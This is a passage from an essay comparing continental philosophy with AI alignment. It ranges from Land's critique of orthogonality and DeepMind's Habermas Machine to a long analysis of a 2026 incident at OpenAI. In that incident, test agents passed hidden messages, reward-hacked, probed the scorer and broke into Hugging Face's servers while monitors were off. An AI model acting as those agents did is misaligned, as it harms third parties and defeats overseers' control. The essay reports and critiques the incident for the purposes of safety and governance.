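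Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the institute Yudkowsky helped found, discussed Land in more detail in *Book Review: Xenosystems* (2024), about a collection of his blog posts. She thinks he refutes the less technical versions of orthogonality, in which intelligence should simply serve the values people already have, because people have to think those values through before they can apply them to the real universe, and doing so changes the values.

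In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor states Nick Land's view more exactly than he did, as the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She rejects this claim because the standard theory of an ideal agent doesn't specify its utility function. She also rejects a strong form of orthogonality, because an agent's goals and beliefs can't always be cleanly separated.

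Jessica Taylor reached Hecker's problem of ontology through decision theory. The problem arises when an agent learns that the things its goal refers to don't exist. Suppose a medieval queen wants to keep her subjects' four humours in balance, and her doctors discover that there are no humours. She now has to decide whether she had cared about how long her subjects lived or how well they felt, and better medicine can't settle that for her. One reader replied that the problem changes little in practice, because alignment matters as much as before unless every superintelligence ends up with values that people could accept.

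When an admirer posted a selection of Land's essays on LessWrong, some readers complained of propaganda and deliberate obscurity. One argued that Land had merely noticed instrumental convergence, which defenders of orthogonality already accept. Another pointed out that nobody in the discussion had linked to a good rebuttal, and said he wouldn't know where to find one.

### The Habermas Machine

In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an article in *Science* describing the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups write a shared statement on a disputed question, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person first writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to compare the drafts in pairs,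 and if one is predicted to beat each of the others by a majority, the group receives that draft. Participants criticise it, and the system writes a new version.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements took account of dissenting opinions while following the majority. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

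Like Habermas, the machine's designers want a statement that everyone in the discussion could accept, and they give each person an equal chance to object. But they leave out the central part of his theory, that people must answer one another's objections. Participants instead write to the machine, which looks for the wording they are likely to approve.

In a case like the reservoir, the statement "The city should balance its need for water with respect for residents" might please four city dwellers and a villager because it doesn't say whether the valley will be flooded. The system can't distinguish people who were convinced by a reason from people who found the statement vague enough to accept. The system could still help them start the argument Habermas wanted if they went on to discuss the statement face to face.

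Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman came closer to asking for reasons in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They drew on Charles Taylor, who had watched the dialogue fail at Royaumont and who distinguishes wanting something from judging it worth wanting. In a trial, a chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to difficult requests, including one for advice about an abortion, and what the AI should pay attention to. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value hadn't been judged the wisest.

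*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Lowe and others, extends this work to institutions. It argues that a well-aligned model can still do harm if the company running it pursues the wrong goals, so both need to be aligned together. Ellul would have recognised the concern but doubted that the company was free to change its goals.

### Who writes, and who replies

Most people who compare the two traditions come from philosophy, political theory or literary studies, and they write about alignment to criticise it. Alignment researchers rarely reply. When they turn to continental philosophy, they usually borrow ideas they can apply, such as Husserl's description of experience or Habermas's idea of discussion, and leave the critique of technology aside. Continental philosophers rarely respond to this work either, and no specialist in Husserl seems to have reviewed Worley's.

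Land is the main exception. He has probably had more replies from alignment writers than Hecker, Schuster and Woods together, although he writes obscurely and most of those who replied dislike his politics. So difficult prose and offensive politics don't always keep a continental writer from getting a hearing. Land published on a blog and argued against a thesis his readers already cared about, calling it by name. Hecker discussed the same thesis more patiently, but in the last chapter of a dissertation of about 180 pages, which few people outside his department had any reason to open. Land's notoriety must also have attracted some readers, so Hecker might still have had no reply if he had posted his chapter on LessWrong.

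## What each tradition could supply the other

Few writers who connect the two traditions say what an engineer or a critic should do differently. Gabriel and Ghazavi come closer in their chapter on value alignment, where they use older work on technology and values to ask what engineers should align AI with.

### How Gabriel and Ghazavi use the older work

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Ghazavi take their main example from a 1980 article by Winner. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over roads near New York, which kept out buses from poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. Later scholars disputed the story, because buses were already banned from many of those roads. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue more generally that no large-scale technology is neutral, because each one changes which outcomes people can reach. That argument doesn't depend on what Moses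 intended, since any road makes some journeys easy and others hard.

Gabriel and Ghazavi mention Heidegger once. They grant that technology's growth may bring out possibilities that nobody can fully foresee, but reply that designers still have some responsibility because people can foresee some of them. This reply gives engineers a practical task, though it doesn't refute Heidegger, who wasn't mainly concerned with forecasting. Gabriel and Ghazavi want designers to consult the people a technology will affect, and to ask "whether to develop certain technologies at all" early on, while changing course is still fairly easy.

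When they turn to AI, they point out that engineers can align a system with its user's instructions, intentions or preferences, but that any of these can be misinformed or unethical. A system also affects people who never use it. They therefore look for principles that people with different moral views could all accept after open discussion. They don't think counting opinions is enough. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, millions of people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and respondents in some countries tended to favour people of higher status.

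Gabriel and Ghazavi show that alignment researchers can draw on Winner's work without accepting everything Ellul or Heidegger wrote. But they say little more about whether to build a technology at all. In the rest of their chapter, they mostly assume that engineers will build AI and ask whose values it should follow.

### What alignment researchers could borrow

Suppose a city wants an AI system to decide who gets public housing. An alignment team would find out what the city wants and check that the system does it. A continental critic would ask who decided that a machine should rank the applicants, and what gave them the right. The city could require a written answer to both questions before anyone chose the system's objective, and let a panel that included people on the waiting list send the project back.

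This would take time, and the panel might not represent the applicants well. The city could also use the panel to approve a decision it had already made. Researchers who fear an AI takeover also object that it doesn't matter who chooses a machine's purpose if engineers can't make the machine follow it. That is a good reason for some people to work on control first, but others can work on the question of purpose at the same time.

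The city could also lose control without any fault in the machine. Officials might keep the power to overrule the system but gradually stop using it. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this, so alignment researchers would have to test the housing office as well. For one week a year, officials could allocate the homes without the system and explain their decisions to the applicants. If they were no longer able to do this, they could not overrule the system in practice. It is hard to decide which lost skills matter, since most people who gave up long division when they got calculators are no worse off.

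Ellul's ethics of nonpower would add the option of not building something even when engineers could make it work safely. A laboratory could publish a list of systems it won't build and explain why. President Nixon made a similar decision in 1969, when he ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could accept the risk of a rival keeping these weapons partly because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

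An AI company might have nothing comparable to fall back on if a rival built a much more capable system. Renunciation is therefore most realistic for products that give no decisive advantage, such as chatbots designed to keep lonely people talking. For the most capable general systems, it would probably require an enforceable agreement.

### What continental critics could borrow

A follower of Ellul may say that a hospital had no choice but to buy scheduling software. The race model and Dafoe's account of competition suggest checking this by asking who the hospital's rivals are, what they would gain if it kept its old system, and how soon. A public hospital with no competitors could probably wait for years. If it still buys the software at once, the cause is more likely to be a government target, a fashion among managers, or the love of efficiency that Ellul described.

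The remedy depends on whether hospitals pursue efficiency because they are competing or because their managers simply like it. Competing hospitals need a rule that binds them all, while managers who like efficiency need a reason to value something else. Checking for competition could even strengthen Ellul's case, because his claim that people want efficiency for its own sake is most convincing where no rival forces it on them. The risk is that critics who use the models may come to treat people's wants as fixed, as the models do, whereas Ellul argued that technique changes what people want.

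Critics could also test their claims about particular systems. Someone who thinks chatbots make everyone reason alike could ask a thousand people to argue about a local dispute, give half of them a chatbot, and count how many different arguments each half produces. The count wouldn't capture everything the critic meant by reasoning, but if both halves produced equally many, the critic would have to state the worry more carefully.

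Ranking dangers would be a bigger change for continental critics. Suppose a foundation can pay ten researchers either to stop AI agents from breaking into computers or to study how AI affects the way judges think. Heidegger's concept of enframing applies to both projects, so it doesn't help the foundation choose. An alignment researcher might estimate that the ten could cut the chance of a serious attack from 10% to 8%. If such an attack would harm a million people, the expected number harmed would fall by 20,000.

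Nobody can produce a similar number for the judges, so a foundation that relied only on such calculations would never fund that work. It could reserve two of the ten posts for potentially serious dangers that nobody can yet estimate, although that share would be arbitrary, as would giving them none.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task with a computer, and meant to keep them apart. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

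*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave the three researchers access to the agents' messages and written reasoning.

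Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking in. But they had also read the published paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text and fail them for cheating.

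Wijk and colleagues found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. The agents were looking for records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get around, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a somewhat different explanation, naming attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI also describes agents that had found the hidden text days earlier and continued the attack because of the scorer. In a summary with the same title as the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave, and that some were looking for solutions or passwords.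 All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused their behaviour.

### An alignment researcher's reading

The two readings below are reconstructions of what each side would probably say, except for findings and proposals credited to someone.

An alignment researcher would begin with the agents' incentives. OpenAI reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The newsletter EHO Musings observes that the test clearly defined success but offered no satisfactory way to fail. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. This is reward hacking,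 as in the boat race, but here it damaged another company.

The researcher would then ask why OpenAI didn't contain the agents. For these tests, the company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for the public, to measure everything the models could do, and it wasn't running its usual monitors of the models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated unusual network activity on 27 June and traced it to agents in an earlier run of the same test, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

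Most of OpenAI's remedies follow from this reading. It plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It is isolating its test computers more strictly and monitoring more of its tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The Decoder reports that METR wants more, and has called for independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused this kind of behaviour and whether a company's remedies would address the cause.

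On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". But it doesn't exactly fit the usual argument for AI takeover. Omohundro expected a machine to protect itself so it could reach its goal, whereas some of these agents gave up their own tasks to gather information for the others. This may be because OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings. If so, researchers can't predict what a thousand cooperating copies will do just by asking what one selfish machine would do.

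The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, called this framing anthropomorphic in a newspaper column, which the university has published in English. The alignment reading doesn't depend on who is right, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers either way.

### Ellul's and Heidegger's questions

Ellul would have asked why OpenAI ran such tests at such a scale. The company says it has to know what a model can do before it can choose the right safeguards. Ellul could accept this and still see self-augmentation, because more capable models required more demanding tests, the tests led to a break-in, and the company responded with more automatic monitoring.

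The investigation followed the same pattern. The agents' records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but say they can't rule them out.

Engineers who took Ellul's question seriously would also treat the number of agents as a risk they could reduce. With 898 tasks, even 20,000 agents would mean more than 20 attempts at each. OpenAI had reasons to run so many, since repeated attempts help researchers estimate how often a model succeeds, and criminals could run many copies too. But the scale also made the test more dangerous. OpenAI says that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with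 the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. If that reduced the share of agents that try it from one in 20 to one in 2,000, about ten of 20,000 agents would still try, and one that succeeded could tell the others how.

Ellul would also have asked what counted as success. For the agents, it was a passing score, while OpenAI took a high score to mean that a model was good at breaking into computers, and would then design safeguards for it. It is less clear which result would have led OpenAI to give the model up. *Jacques Ellul's technique and generative AI*, a blog post about AI companies rather than this incident, describes a podcaster's complaint that companies like OpenAI keep improving their means without quite arguing for their ends. OpenAI's stated end, to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is too general to determine when a test should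 stop.

Heidegger would have asked how the agents and computers appeared to the people in charge. A Heideggerian might say that OpenAI's staff saw the outage as the loss of a resource, and restored it. A simpler explanation is that one team had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know that the messages existed or what they meant. OpenAI can improve this with a clear rule about whom to tell, and nothing in Heidegger's account would have led it to that rule.

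A critic who followed Ellul and Heidegger would probably recommend smaller tests, or none, and might also tell OpenAI not to build models this persistent. Hugging Face had no say in a test that put its servers at risk, so the critic could reasonably ask what right OpenAI had to take that risk. But engineers would learn little from this reading about which faults to repair. Following it could also make things worse if companies stopped testing but kept building the models, because nobody would then know what the models could do.

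### Using both readings

OpenAI could use both readings if it wrote a safety case for the test as well as for the model. It would have to explain why it needed the test and so many agents, who outside the company could be harmed, and which result would end the project. Engineers would then present evidence that they could contain the agents. In July, this process might have led OpenAI to start with a few hundred agents and run the 198 unsolved tasks separately, with monitors on. It would still have needed to run those tasks, because a model that suddenly solved them would have revealed a new ability.

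Dafoe's mechanism helps assign blame. OpenAI already had the monitors, and it later estimated that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A short delay to switch them on would probably not have made the company fall behind its competitors. Competition may have hurried everyone, but it doesn't seem to have forced OpenAI to leave them off. A follower of Ellul who blamed technique as a whole would excuse the people who could have decided differently.

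Heidegger might have objected that a safety case turns his question into one more procedure. The failed safety case for the Nimrod aircraft gives that objection some support. A safety case would matter only if someone could say that the test shouldn't go ahead and have that answer respected. OpenAI's later pauses show that a company can stop some of its work, at least for a while. But the two readings can't be fully combined if the critic concludes that nobody should build such models, because no improvement to the test would meet that objection.

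The question of who decides applies to the investigation too. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's safeguards and response were good enough. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything important that it removed. They praise its openness, but also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. In many countries, air accident investigators have a legal right to examine a crash without the airline's invitation. A similar law for AI would let investigators choose their own questions, and alignment researchers could advise on which records companies should have to keep.
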